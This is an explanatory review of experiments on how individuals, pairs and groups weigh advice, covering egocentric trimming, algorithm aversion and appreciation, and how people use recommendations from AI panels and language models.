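Minson and Mueller asked individuals and pairs to estimate percentages, such as the share of households that own pets, and then showed them estimates from another individual or pair. Individuals gave this advice an average weight of 32.3%, and pairs 19.5%. Pairs were more confident in their first estimates, but those estimates were not significantly more accurate. Their final estimates would have been more accurate if they had weighted advice as heavily as individuals did. Minson and Mueller concluded that making a judgment together leads people to undervalue outside views, partly because it makes them more confident.

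Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt objected in 2013 that pairs and individuals should not give advice the same weight. If everyone is equally accurate, an individual with one adviser has two opinions to combine and should give the advice a weight of 50%. A pair with one adviser has three opinions to combine and should give it 33%. The table shows this rule applied to Minson and Mueller's data.

| Decision-maker | Adviser | Weight if every person counts equally | Actual weight | Shortfall (points) |
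|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Individual | 50.0% | 31.6% | 18.4 |
| Individual | Pair | 66.7% | 33.2% | 33.5 |
| Pair | Individual | 33.3% | 19.1% | 14.2 |
| Pair | Pair | 50.0% | 19.9% | 30.1 |

By this standard, pairs and individuals discounted advice about equally.

Minson and Mueller replied that two people who start talking before either has made an estimate do not hold two independent opinions. In their data, the pairs' first estimates were off by 40.4 percentage points on average, while the average of two individuals' separate estimates was off by 34.4 points. They calculated that pairs should have given an individual's advice a weight of about 53%, not significantly different from 50% but far above 33%.

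The formula for the best weight shows why independence matters so much here. Suppose all three people are equally accurate, the adviser's errors are independent, and the pair's estimate is the average of its members' opinions. If the members' errors have correlation r, then:

best weight of advice = (1 + r) / (3 + r)

The advice should get a weight of 1/3 if the two members' errors are unrelated (r = 0), 0.43 if they are moderately correlated (r = 0.5), and 1/2 if they are identical (r = 1). The dispute is therefore mostly about how much more correlated two people's errors become when they talk.

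The best weight for the adviser's opinion also depends on why the members' estimates are correlated. If one member's guess pulls the other's towards it, the adviser's opinion deserves more weight because it is the only one independent of the others. But if all three people overestimate for the same reason, the best weight stays at 1/3.

### What the follow-up found

In 2019, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt reported three further experiments with 303 pairs and 194 individuals, all university students. In the first experiment, pairs gave advice an average weight of 0.23, while individuals gave it 0.36.

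Pairs gave advice less weight than individuals did, whether or not their own first estimates were more accurate. On the original percentage questions, pairs' first estimates were no more accurate than individuals', yet pairs gave advice a weight of 0.22, compared with 0.34 for individuals. On questions that people were about as likely to overestimate as to underestimate, pairs were much more accurate, with a typical error of 32% against 56% for individuals. On those questions, pairs gave advice a weight of 0.23 and individuals 0.40. Pairs seem to assume that they are more accurate than individuals, and don't notice when they aren't.

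The other two experiments tested the effect of talking first. Some pairs wrote down separate estimates before their discussion, while others began talking immediately.

| Decision-maker | Average error on percentage questions, all three experiments | Weight of advice, second experiment | Weight of advice, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 16.2 points | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Pairs who talked immediately | 15.3 points | 0.21 | 0.23 |
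| Pairs who wrote estimates first | 14.2 points | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Pairs who talked immediately lost more than half of the accuracy that a second person could have added, but they did not take significantly more advice to make up for it. Minson and Mueller were therefore right that discussion reduces independence, and Schultze and his co-authors were right that pairs should usually give advice less weight than individuals do. Confidence accounted for only about a tenth of the difference in weights, so overconfidence was a smaller cause than Minson and Mueller suggested.

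How much accuracy a pair loses by giving advice too little weight depends on how similar its members' errors are. Suppose each person's error variance is 1. A pair with independent errors that gives advice a weight of 0.23 has a final error variance of 0.35, close to the minimum of 0.33. If the members' errors are identical, the same weight results in a variance of 0.65, compared with 0.50 at the best weight. Such a pair would gain more from forming separate opinions first than from taking more advice.

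### Larger groups and consensus

Across the three experiments, pairs gave advice almost exactly two-thirds of the weight that individuals gave it, which is the ratio of 1/3 to 1/2. Schultze and his co-authors extended this pattern to a group of N people with one adviser:

expected weight of advice = 1/(N + 1) × (individual's weight / 0.5)

The first term is the adviser's equal share, and the second is how much individuals discount advice. If individuals give advice a weight of 0.36, a group of five should give it 0.12. This prediction is an extrapolation from pairs, and larger groups differ in at least one important way, because they can split into a majority and a minority.

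In *Advice taking by groups*, Larson, Tindale and Yoon (2020) used a quantity-estimation task to test their main hypothesis, that groups discount advice more than individuals do once the members have agreed on an answer. The hypothesis is plausible because using the advice would mean reopening a question the group has settled, and members may also take their agreement as proof that they are right.

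Agreement within a group is good evidence only if the members reached their views separately. If five equally accurate people have independent errors, they should give an outside adviser's estimate a weight of 0.17. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because four of them deferred to the first speaker, the weight should be 0.38. A group that gives the estimate a weight of 0.12 is therefore nearly right if its members' errors are independent, but discounts the advice far too much if they are correlated to that degree.

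A group's use of advice may also depend on how much its members want to understand the question. Yoon, Larson and colleagues (2023) report this link in *Epistemic motivation facilitates advice seeking and utilization by groups*.

### Leaders with advisers and groups of equals

Governments often give the final decision to one leader who listens to several advisers. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, compared this arrangement with groups of equals and with people who decided alone. The groups talked in online chatrooms. Each of three large experiments tested a bias that can make leaders more hawkish, meaning readier to use threats or force:

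- **Risk-taking to avoid losses.** Participants chose a response to an epidemic after reading about either the lives it would save or the lives that would be lost.
- **Seeing hostile intent.** Participants judged whether a harmful military incident was deliberate. The number of deaths varied.
- **Distrusting an adversary's proposal.** Participants evaluated the same proposal with different authors.

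Neither the groups of equals nor the leaders with advisers showed significantly less bias than individuals. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (Harvard Gazette, 2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as a "panacea".

The experiments do not show how much weight the leaders gave their advisers. The leaders may have ignored good advice, or the advisers may have shared their bias. The second explanation is probably at least part of the answer, because everyone in a group read the same scenario. Giving more weight to advice with the same bias would not have helped. A useful variation would describe the scenario to the leader in terms of deaths and to the advisers in terms of lives saved.

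Groups may also react less than individuals to new information. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports another foreign-policy experiment, in which groups first judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and then revised that judgment less when they received new information. Pairs respond to advice in a similar way. Revising less could be reasonable if the group's first judgment combined several independent views, but not if the members had talked one another into it.

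Advisers seem to influence real leaders. In a 2022 talk, Kertzer presented data on 2,881 foreign-policy discussions between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. US policy tended to involve more conflict when the advisers as a group were more hawkish, even after the researchers considered several ways the choice of advisers could explain the link. A historical study cannot rule out every such explanation, but this one suggests that the main danger for a leader is often having advisers who all lean the same way, rather than failing to listen.

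### Choosing among several opinions

Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) found that when advisers disagree, people tend to drop the opinions furthest from their own and combine the rest. They call this "egocentric trimming" in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*.

Suppose someone dates an event to 1800, and four other people say 1810, 1850, 1860 and 1870. Simple rules for combining the five opinions give different answers:

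| Rule | What the decision-maker does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Counts all five equally | 1838 |
| Median | Takes the middle opinion | 1850 |
| Egocentric trimming | Drops 1860 and 1870, the two furthest from 1800, and averages the rest | 1820 |
| Consensus trimming | Drops the lowest and highest, 1800 and 1870, and averages the rest | 1840 |

Decision-makers who use egocentric trimming always keep their own guess and discard the advice most likely to correct it. With consensus trimming, they treat their own guess like any other, and in this case they discard it.

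In the first experiment, 170 students estimated the dates of 24 historical events. They then saw two, four or eight estimates drawn at random from those of earlier students, and answered again. They earned 25 cents for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

The advice reduced the students' average error by 27% with two opinions, 28% with four and 33% with eight. They kept their first answer about 39% of the time, although fewer than 5% of first answers were correct. Egocentric trimming described their final answers best with four or eight opinions, while the median fitted slightly better with two. In all three conditions, taking the median would have been more accurate than the students' final answers.

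Dropping extreme opinions can be sensible. If one estimate in ten is wildly wrong, four estimates have a 34% chance of including at least one such error, and eight have a 57% chance. Using the median limits the effect of these errors. But people go wrong when they judge how extreme an opinion is by its distance from their own guess, because their own guess may be the one that is wildly wrong.

A second experiment, with 75 students, varied the distance of the advice more precisely. For every question, the computer generated one estimate near the student's own and one three times as far away. Students gave their own opinion a weight of 0.71, compared with the 0.33 it would have had if all three opinions counted equally. Students whose first answers were more accurate gave their own opinion a weight of 0.83, and the others 0.60. It was reasonable for the more accurate students to rely more on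 themselves, but even the less accurate students gave their own opinion too much weight by the equal-weight standard.

Disagreement among advisers may also make people distrust all of them. Yaniv and Milyavsky mention a 2005 news report about a ban in India on rival monsoon forecasts. The government said the ban would stop conflicting predictions from confusing the public. Such a ban also hides evidence that forecasters are unsure.

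#### Why extra opinions add less and less

Extra opinions add little partly because people's errors are correlated, which limits the gain however well the advice is used. If every two people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging three equally accurate opinions reduces the typical error by 27% compared with a single opinion. Averaging five reduces it by 34% and nine by 39%, and no number of opinions can reduce it by more than 45%. A few advisers with different sources of information can therefore be more useful than many who have read the same things.

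### Advice that already combines several opinions

Some advice, such as a committee's forecast or the average of a survey, combines the opinions of many people. If those people formed their opinions independently, the advice deserves more weight than one person's.

People don't always give a group's advice extra weight. In Minson and Mueller's experiment, individuals gave a pair's advice a weight of 33.2% and a single person's advice 31.6%. Schultze and his co-authors considered this the more important failure, because decision-makers seemed to recognise the value of a second person when they worked in pairs themselves, but not when the advice came from a pair. They found the same result in the first of their 2019 experiments.

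One weakness of this comparison is that the pairs who gave advice had also talked before forming separate opinions. Minson and Mueller calculated that an individual should have given a pair's advice a weight of only 47%. If so, people were right to treat pairs and individuals as about equally good advisers, and were wrong only to discount both. The inconsistency remains, because pairs acted as though their own discussion had made them more accurate.

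Other research has found that people do consider the number of advisers. The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues also counted an average of many estimates as high-quality advice, and people gave high-quality advice more weight. People may notice the value of a large crowd more easily than that of a second person. To test this fairly, experimenters would have to tell participants how many people contributed to the advice and whether those people had formed their opinions separately.

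### Groups that consult an AI

Pairs resist advice after they have agreed on an answer. A group that sees an AI's recommendation before it discusses the question may behave differently, as Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 326 people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Ninety-three people worked alone. The rest worked in 92 groups of two or three, and each group had to reach a unanimous decision in a chatroom. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that US courts have used. COMPAS was right for only 57% of the defendants in the pool.

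| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool overall | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct decisions | 55% | 58% (difference not significant) |

Groups followed the tool more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This may be because, in the chat logs, some groups began by discussing the recommendation and others used it as a tiebreaker when members could not agree. An AI can therefore settle a disagreement without giving anyone a better argument. However, participants could not record a first judgment on these cases, so some of their agreement with the tool may be coincidence.

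The extra reliance made little difference to accuracy because the tool was hardly better than a coin toss. If people had behaved the same way with a tool that was right 90% of the time, groups would have been correct in about 72% of cases and individuals in 61%. Whether relying more on AI helps or hurts depends on how accurate the tool is, so the experiment is not evidence that groups handle AI advice badly in general.

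Groups were also more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the tool. They were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, while individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white defendants. In an exploratory analysis, groups whose members judged defendants in more varied ways relied less on the tool but were no more accurate.

*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, a later and much smaller experiment by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, suggests the opposite. Twenty-two individuals and a handful of four-person teams worked on 19 logic puzzles. A scripted assistant, made to look like a chatbot, answered 13 of the 19 correctly (68%). All participants first answered privately. Individuals then consulted the assistant, while teams consulted it either before or after their discussion.

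Individuals finished with 69% correct, teams that talked first with 75%, and teams that saw the AI first with 79%. The AI's wrong answers misled teams less often than they misled individuals. The teams that talked first relied on the AI least, which fits the idea that groups defend an answer once they have agreed on it.

Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers is still the most powerful way to improve performance, but their figures for the teams that talked first do not clearly support this. Those teams rose from 50% to 58% correct after discussion, then to 75% after consulting the AI. They could keep talking at that stage, so the second gain was not due to the AI alone. The sample is too small to settle the matter, and its size is unclear because the paper mentions six teams but its error counts fit seven.

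The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their conflicting results. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can often show the others why the answer is right, which helps a team reject a bad recommendation, but nobody in a chatroom can prove that a defendant will reoffend. The puzzle-solvers also committed to private answers before they saw the AI's recommendation, so they had something to compare it with.

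### Panels of AI advisers

A person can now put the same question to several AI systems. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested whether this helps. In their main study, 260 people in Japan each judged 50 cases on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. For each case, they answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right on 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the explanations.

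With three AIs instead of one, decision accuracy rose from 71% to 74% in the income task and from 64% to 68% in the dating task, but did not differ significantly in the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

People gained less than a panel could in principle offer. If the AIs' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The real panels were probably less accurate than this, because all the models were trained on the same 500 cases and were likely to make some of the same mistakes.

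Whether the AIs agreed had a larger effect than how many there were. The table covers panels of three, and only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched to a two-to-one majority | Kept a correct answer against a unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a two-to-one majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
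| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Tsuchiya and Baba interpret the response to unanimous panels as over-reliance. Participants gave up some correct answers, but this does not prove over-reliance, since anyone who follows a better adviser will sometimes do so. In the reoffending and dating tasks, participants became more accurate after seeing a unanimous panel, so following it helped on balance. The income task is better evidence of over-reliance. The reported averages imply that when participants in that task disagreed with a unanimous panel, the panel was right only about half the time. Participants still switched in 84% of these cases, and their accuracy did not improve.

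A single dissenting AI made people less likely to give up a correct answer. With five AIs, participants became more accurate after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion, but near-even splits probably also occurred on the hardest cases, where the majority was unreliable.

The weight a unanimous panel deserves depends on how its members came to agree, which a decision-maker can't tell from the matching answers alone. Three independent AIs that are each right 70% of the time will be right in 93% of the cases where they all agree. If all three share one answer on half of the questions, that figure falls to 76%.

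AI advisers may share human biases as well as one another's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants in the foreign-policy experiments by Kertzer and colleagues. In five of six comparisons, changes to the scenario moved the simulated groups in the same direction as the human ones. The model was imitating people, so this does not show that it would have the same biases when giving advice. But a leader can't assume that a panel of simulated experts will correct the errors of a human panel.

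## Advice from algorithms compared with advice from people

Psychologists compared algorithms with human judgment long before modern AI. In this research, an algorithm is any rule that turns data into a forecast, from a simple average to an AI model. As Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey recount in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954 and found that statistical rules beat people at predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. Experts did not believe him, and for decades researchers assumed that people distrust algorithms.

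Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm and not a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Experiments that seem to disagree about which is more common often make different comparisons. Suppose a manager has to forecast next year's sales:

- **Algorithm against another person.** The manager receives the same forecast from either a computer program or a colleague. Does the source change how much weight it gets?
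- **Algorithm against oneself.** The manager chooses between the program's forecast and their own. Someone who prefers their own forecast may simply be discounting advice, and might have ignored a colleague too.
- **Before against after an error.** The manager has seen the program make a bad forecast. Does trust in it fall further than trust in a colleague who made the same mistake?

### After the algorithm errs

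Dietvorst and his co-authors coined the term "algorithm aversion." In three of their five studies, participants played admissions officers and predicted the percentile MBA students had reached in their class. In the other two, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks with the same information.

In four of the studies, the researchers varied what people saw before they chose a forecaster. Some saw the model's forecasts next to the right answers, some saw a human's, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their bonus. The human forecaster was the participant themselves in most studies and an earlier participant in the last one.

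The human forecasters' average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students, and almost twice as large in forecasts about airline passengers. But in all four studies, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of those who saw both forecasters, 83% had seen the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

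People lost confidence in the model but not in themselves. In the first study, those who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen both forecasters rated it at 2.63. Both groups rated their confidence in their own forecasts at about 2.7.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because it was not very good at the student task. It came within five percentiles of the right answer less than a fifth of the time, and its average error was about 23 percentiles. If the students' true percentiles were evenly spread, answering 50 every time would have given an average error of 25. But preferring the human forecasts was a mistake, because they were off by about 27 to 29 percentiles, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

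The choice was also all or nothing, so it doesn't show how much weight people would have given the model if they could combine its forecasts with their own. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Part of the reluctance may therefore come from having to give up the decision completely, which judge-advisor experiments don't require.

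Later experiments compared algorithms with human advisers and measured how much people used the advice. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, found no general preference for human advice, but after receiving bad advice, people reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice.

*Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, a 2026 conference talk by Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, reported two preregistered studies that tried and failed to produce algorithm aversion. Participants received feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect, which should trigger aversion, yet they still discounted identical advice less when they thought it came from an algorithm. Seeing an algorithm err therefore does not reliably make people prefer a human adviser. One possible explanation for the difference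 from studies that did find aversion is that a conspicuous failure damages trust in an algorithm more than a record of small errors does.

### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues isolated the effect of the source by giving people identical advice and changing only whether it was attributed to people or to an algorithm. Both attributions were truthful because the advice was the average of earlier participants' estimates. The table shows the results, including those of two follow-up experiments in which the human adviser was a single person.

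| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" or "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight, from a photograph (Experiment 1A) | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in the next chart (Experiment 1B) | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attracted one stranger would be to another (Experiment 1C) | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The photograph again, with one person as the human adviser (Experiment 2) | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
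| A visual estimate, with advice from one person or an algorithm pooling 314 people | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people (algorithm appreciation) even when judging romantic attraction, where they might be expected to trust human intuition. Logg and colleagues described that experiment to 119 researchers who study judgment and decisions, and these researchers predicted on average that participants would give more weight to the human advice.

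Participants knew almost nothing about either source, and may have given the algorithm's advice more weight because they reasonably guessed it would be more accurate, not because they liked algorithms. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm is, the most common kind of answer was a calculation or an equation. The experiments are therefore evidence of how people respond to something they think of as a calculation, and people may respond differently to a chatbot.

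People can favour algorithms over other people and still use them far too little. In the last experiment in the table, participants knew how many people's estimates the advice was based on. If participants and advisers were all equally accurate, one person's estimate should have received a weight of 0.5, and the algorithm's average of 314 estimates should have received 314/315, or almost 1. Participants gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's about 0.34, a difference of 0.10 when it should have been about 0.50.

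People consider what an adviser can see, whether they believe the adviser is a human or an AI. Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025), in *Seeing Things Differently*, asked 275 people to estimate the number of objects in a jar, then showed them another estimate and the angle from which the adviser had viewed the jar. All the advice came from humans, but 75 participants believed it came from an AI. These participants discounted it less than the others did. Both groups gave advice more weight when the adviser had the better view.

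### Algorithm against oneself

In Experiment 3, Logg and colleagues used the airline task to separate distrust of algorithms from attachment to one's own judgment. The 403 participants had no information about anyone's past accuracy. Among those choosing between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

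The algorithm was the same in both conditions, and participants were about equally confident in it. The alternative was either their own estimate, in which they rated their confidence at 2.86 out of 5, or another participant's, which they rated at 2.53. The 22-percentage-point gap between the conditions is therefore better evidence of egocentrism than of algorithm aversion. Many earlier experiments compared the algorithm only with the participant's own judgment, so they may have overstated how much people distrust algorithms.

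*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pensions, also compares AI advice with people's own judgment. In it, 400 South Korean employees chose a hypothetical investment portfolio and then saw an AI recommendation that was either aggressive or conservative. The typical person who revised their portfolio made about half of the recommended change, along with other changes the AI had not suggested.

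A weight of one half is higher than the 0.39 average in judge-advisor experiments, but it describes only people who revised. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people followed the advice because it came from an AI. The advice changed how much risk people took, but made no detectable difference to how well their portfolios performed for that level of risk.

### What the meta-analyses found

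Two large meta-analyses from 2025 combine the evidence using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individuals typically vary). In the photograph experiment, for example, the weights differed by 0.15 and the standard deviation was about 0.36, so d was about 0.42. Here, a positive d means people favoured AI and a negative d means they favoured humans.

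*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Xin Qin, Chen Chen and colleagues, *Psychological Bulletin*, 2025) covers 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people favour AI only if it seems more capable than humans and personal treatment seems unnecessary. When both conditions held, people favoured AI (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, they favoured humans (d = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37).

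The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the four combinations. These figures exclude eight outliers:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People favour AI more when it seems more capable, but capability does not seem to be enough when they want personal treatment. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor even when an AI is better at identifying skin cancer, because they feel the decision requires an understanding of their circumstances. However, the −0.43 comes from only 14 samples, compared with 46 for the 0.27.

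The framework also leaves much unexplained. Even when AI seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, 80% of new results would be expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some studies of this kind should still find aversion.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). An effect of that size on the weight of advice would be a difference of about 0.08, assuming the same standard deviation as in the photograph experiment. Most of the studies measured other outcomes, such as how competent an AI seemed or how people felt about it.

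Aversion has shrunk over time. The average was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards, according to the team's published output, *Descriptive Statistics*. In the later period, people judged AI about as favourably as humans (0.02), for example on competence, but their feelings (−0.17) and behavioural responses (−0.19) were still somewhat negative. The newest studies date from 2023, so they can't show how people respond to the AI systems of 2026. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis of 287 effects, also found a small and declining reluctance to accept AI.

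People's preferences also depend on which humans the AI is compared with. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, people favoured human experts over AI (−0.27) but had no preference between AI and non-experts (0.01). This helps reconcile the average aversion with the results of Logg and colleagues, whose participants compared the algorithm with ordinary people. Preferring an expert isn't necessarily a mistake, because the expert may be more accurate.

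The two meta-analyses have conflicting results for robots. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms, but Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to robots were the most negative (−0.83). The latter figure is based on only 13 effects, so the robot results are a weak basis for conclusions about AI advisers in either direction.

### Judging advice and acting on it

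A person can rate an AI's advice highly and still not follow it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, by Manhui Jin and colleagues, which separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to accept it. Bystanders rated human and AI content about equally, whereas people who had to decide generally preferred human advice. For example, people rated health plans from an AI as highly as those from a human, but were more likely to adopt the human's plan.

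This seems to conflict with Logg and colleagues' experiments, in which participants made real judgments and gave algorithms more weight. The stakes may explain the difference. Jin and colleagues found that the preference for human advice was weaker when a decision felt distant, for instance because it had little personal relevance. Guessing a stranger's weight has less personal relevance than adopting a health plan.

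Other research distinguishes what people think of an adviser from how much its advice influences them. Aydin and Malle's *Dissociated Responses to AI* treats assessing advice and evaluating its source as two distinct processes. In two surveys, AI advice persuaded people as strongly as human advice did. Himmelstein and Budescu found in 2023 that people's preference for human or algorithmic forecasts did not predict whether or how they used the forecasts.

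Surveys of trust are a poor substitute for measuring the weight of advice. Only 67 of the 440 effects in Zehnle and colleagues' data came from measures of behaviour. Those 67 effects averaged −0.14, which was not significantly different from zero or from the average of the other effects. The broad finding of aversion to algorithms is thus mostly evidence about what people think, feel or intend.

### Advice that combines people and algorithms

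Much advice comes from a person working with an algorithm, such as a doctor who checks a computer's diagnosis. People might trust this combination more than either source alone because they expect the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, compared three sources of advice in judge-advisor experiments: an algorithm, a human expert, and a system that combined human judgment with an algorithm. Participants expected the combination to be the most accurate, but did not use its advice more. Telling them how accurate the advice was increased their use of all three sources, and they used the more accurate sources more, whatever their type. Darrah and colleagues also found that people gave combined advice no more weight than purely algorithmic advice, however the combination was described.

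*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with a large savings bank in Germany. Customers followed financial advice more closely when it came from a banker working with an AI than when it was purely AI-generated. The study covered real decisions by 137 customers, according to HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work.

*My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* attributes the customers' extra reliance mostly to the emotional appeal of having a person involved, not to a belief that the banker improved the advice. This could explain why the laboratory experiments found no such effect, since a description of human involvement on a screen has less emotional appeal than a banker, and the customers were deciding about their own money. A human intermediary could therefore make people follow AI advice more closely without making it more accurate, even when the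 advice is poor. The bankers in this experiment did not necessarily make the AI's advice worse.

### Professionals who trust AI with only part of the job

Professionals may trust an AI's judgment on some aspects of a decision and not others. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* describes this pattern among investment professionals and reports two randomised experiments, a field study and interviews. By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* found that national security professionals heavily discounted all advice.

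These professionals judge investments using explicit knowledge, such as facts that someone can write down and check, and tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to put into words. They believed AI could use explicit knowledge well but were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge.

As a result, they responded differently to the AI's recommendations for and against investing. Advice not to invest significantly influenced their evaluations, because they thought explicit criteria alone could justify a rejection. Advice to invest had no significant effect. It prompted them to examine the investment's less tangible qualities themselves, and they often disagreed with the AI. Human advice did not produce this difference, so a general fear of losses does not explain it.

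An AI with no bias toward funding or rejecting proposals can therefore make an investor more cautious. Suppose an investor would fund 50 of 100 proposals. The AI advises against 20 of those 50 and recommends 20 of the other 50. If the investor follows the AI in half of all their disagreements, they still fund 50 proposals. If they follow it in half of the disagreements where it advises against funding, but never where it recommends funding, they fund 40.

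This asymmetry makes sense if the AI can't judge the tacit criteria. A good investment has to meet both the explicit and the tacit criteria, so the investor can reject a proposal that fails the explicit ones without knowing whether it would meet the rest, which they would need to know to accept it. But if the AI is better at tacit judgments than the investor believes, the investor will miss good investments. Investors could check for this by recording the proposals that the AI recommended and they rejected, and seeing how those perform if someone else funds them.

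## How people weigh advice from language models

In most experiments on algorithms, the advice is a number on a screen, but a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers in sentences. It can give reasons, reply to objections, write fluently about almost anything and adapt to its user. More accurate advice deserves more weight whatever its form, and these abilities can either help people judge how accurate the advice is or mislead them about it.

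Researchers measure how people respond to advice from language models in three ways. Stated trust is what people say about the adviser, such as how reliable they think it is. Reported compliance is whether they say they followed the advice or would follow it. Measured revision compares their judgments before and after the advice, as the weight of advice does, and is the only one of the three that shows how far a judgment moved. The three measures often give different results.

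### Weights when the advice is only a number

Researchers can also present a chatbot's advice as a number alone, to test how people respond to the source without the conversation. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), 87 students in Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each a human had written. GPT-2, an early language model, had written the rest. After each estimate, students saw either ChatGPT's estimate (using GPT-4) or another student's, and answered again. In 2025, another 133 students did the same task with advice from ChatGPT, linguists or students in the earlier sessions.

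| Source of advice | Year | Average error of the advice (percentage points) | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 27.9 | 0.59 |
| Other students | 2023–24 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| Linguists | 2025 | 30.8 | 0.55 |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 27.8 | 0.51 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 28.4 | 0.32 |

In the first sessions, students gave ChatGPT's advice almost twice as much weight as other students' advice, although it was barely more accurate. The students' own first estimates were off by about 29 points, so the best weight for either source was slightly above 0.5, if average errors are a fair guide to error variance. By that estimate, students gave ChatGPT's advice only a little too much weight and one another's far too little. Their average error fell by about 3 points with ChatGPT's advice and by about 1.5 points with other students' advice.

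In the 2025 sessions, students gave more weight to advice from linguists than to advice from ChatGPT. The linguists' advice was less accurate, perhaps because they weren't paid for accuracy. The students also gave ChatGPT less weight than those in the first sessions had. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI had changed, but the 2025 sessions used different students, who answered a survey about AI before the task instead of after it. Much stronger models than GPT-4 have since appeared, and a weight near 0.5 would be too low for a model that is clearly more accurate than its user.

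#### A company AI and a personal AI

Employees may get a recommendation from their employer's AI and then ask their own chatbot for a second opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) simulated this with 69 participants who played city managers and made forecasts, such as how many people would apply for a grant. Participants received preset numbers labelled as advice from a company AI, a personal AI or a human expert, and the study used no live model.

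When participants saw both AIs' advice, their final forecasts put a weight of 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the company AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. These weights are close to the equal thirds that would be sensible if all three were equally accurate and independent, but the advice was probably better than the participants' own forecasts. In a later set of rounds, participants' final forecasts were off by 30.3 on average, while the midpoint of the two AIs' advice was off by 25.0.

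With one adviser at a time, the ranking of the sources depended on the method of calculation:

| Source | Weight that best fits all forecasts together | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The first method gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the participant's own forecast. The differences between sources are small compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, so the experiment does not show that people prefer one source to another.

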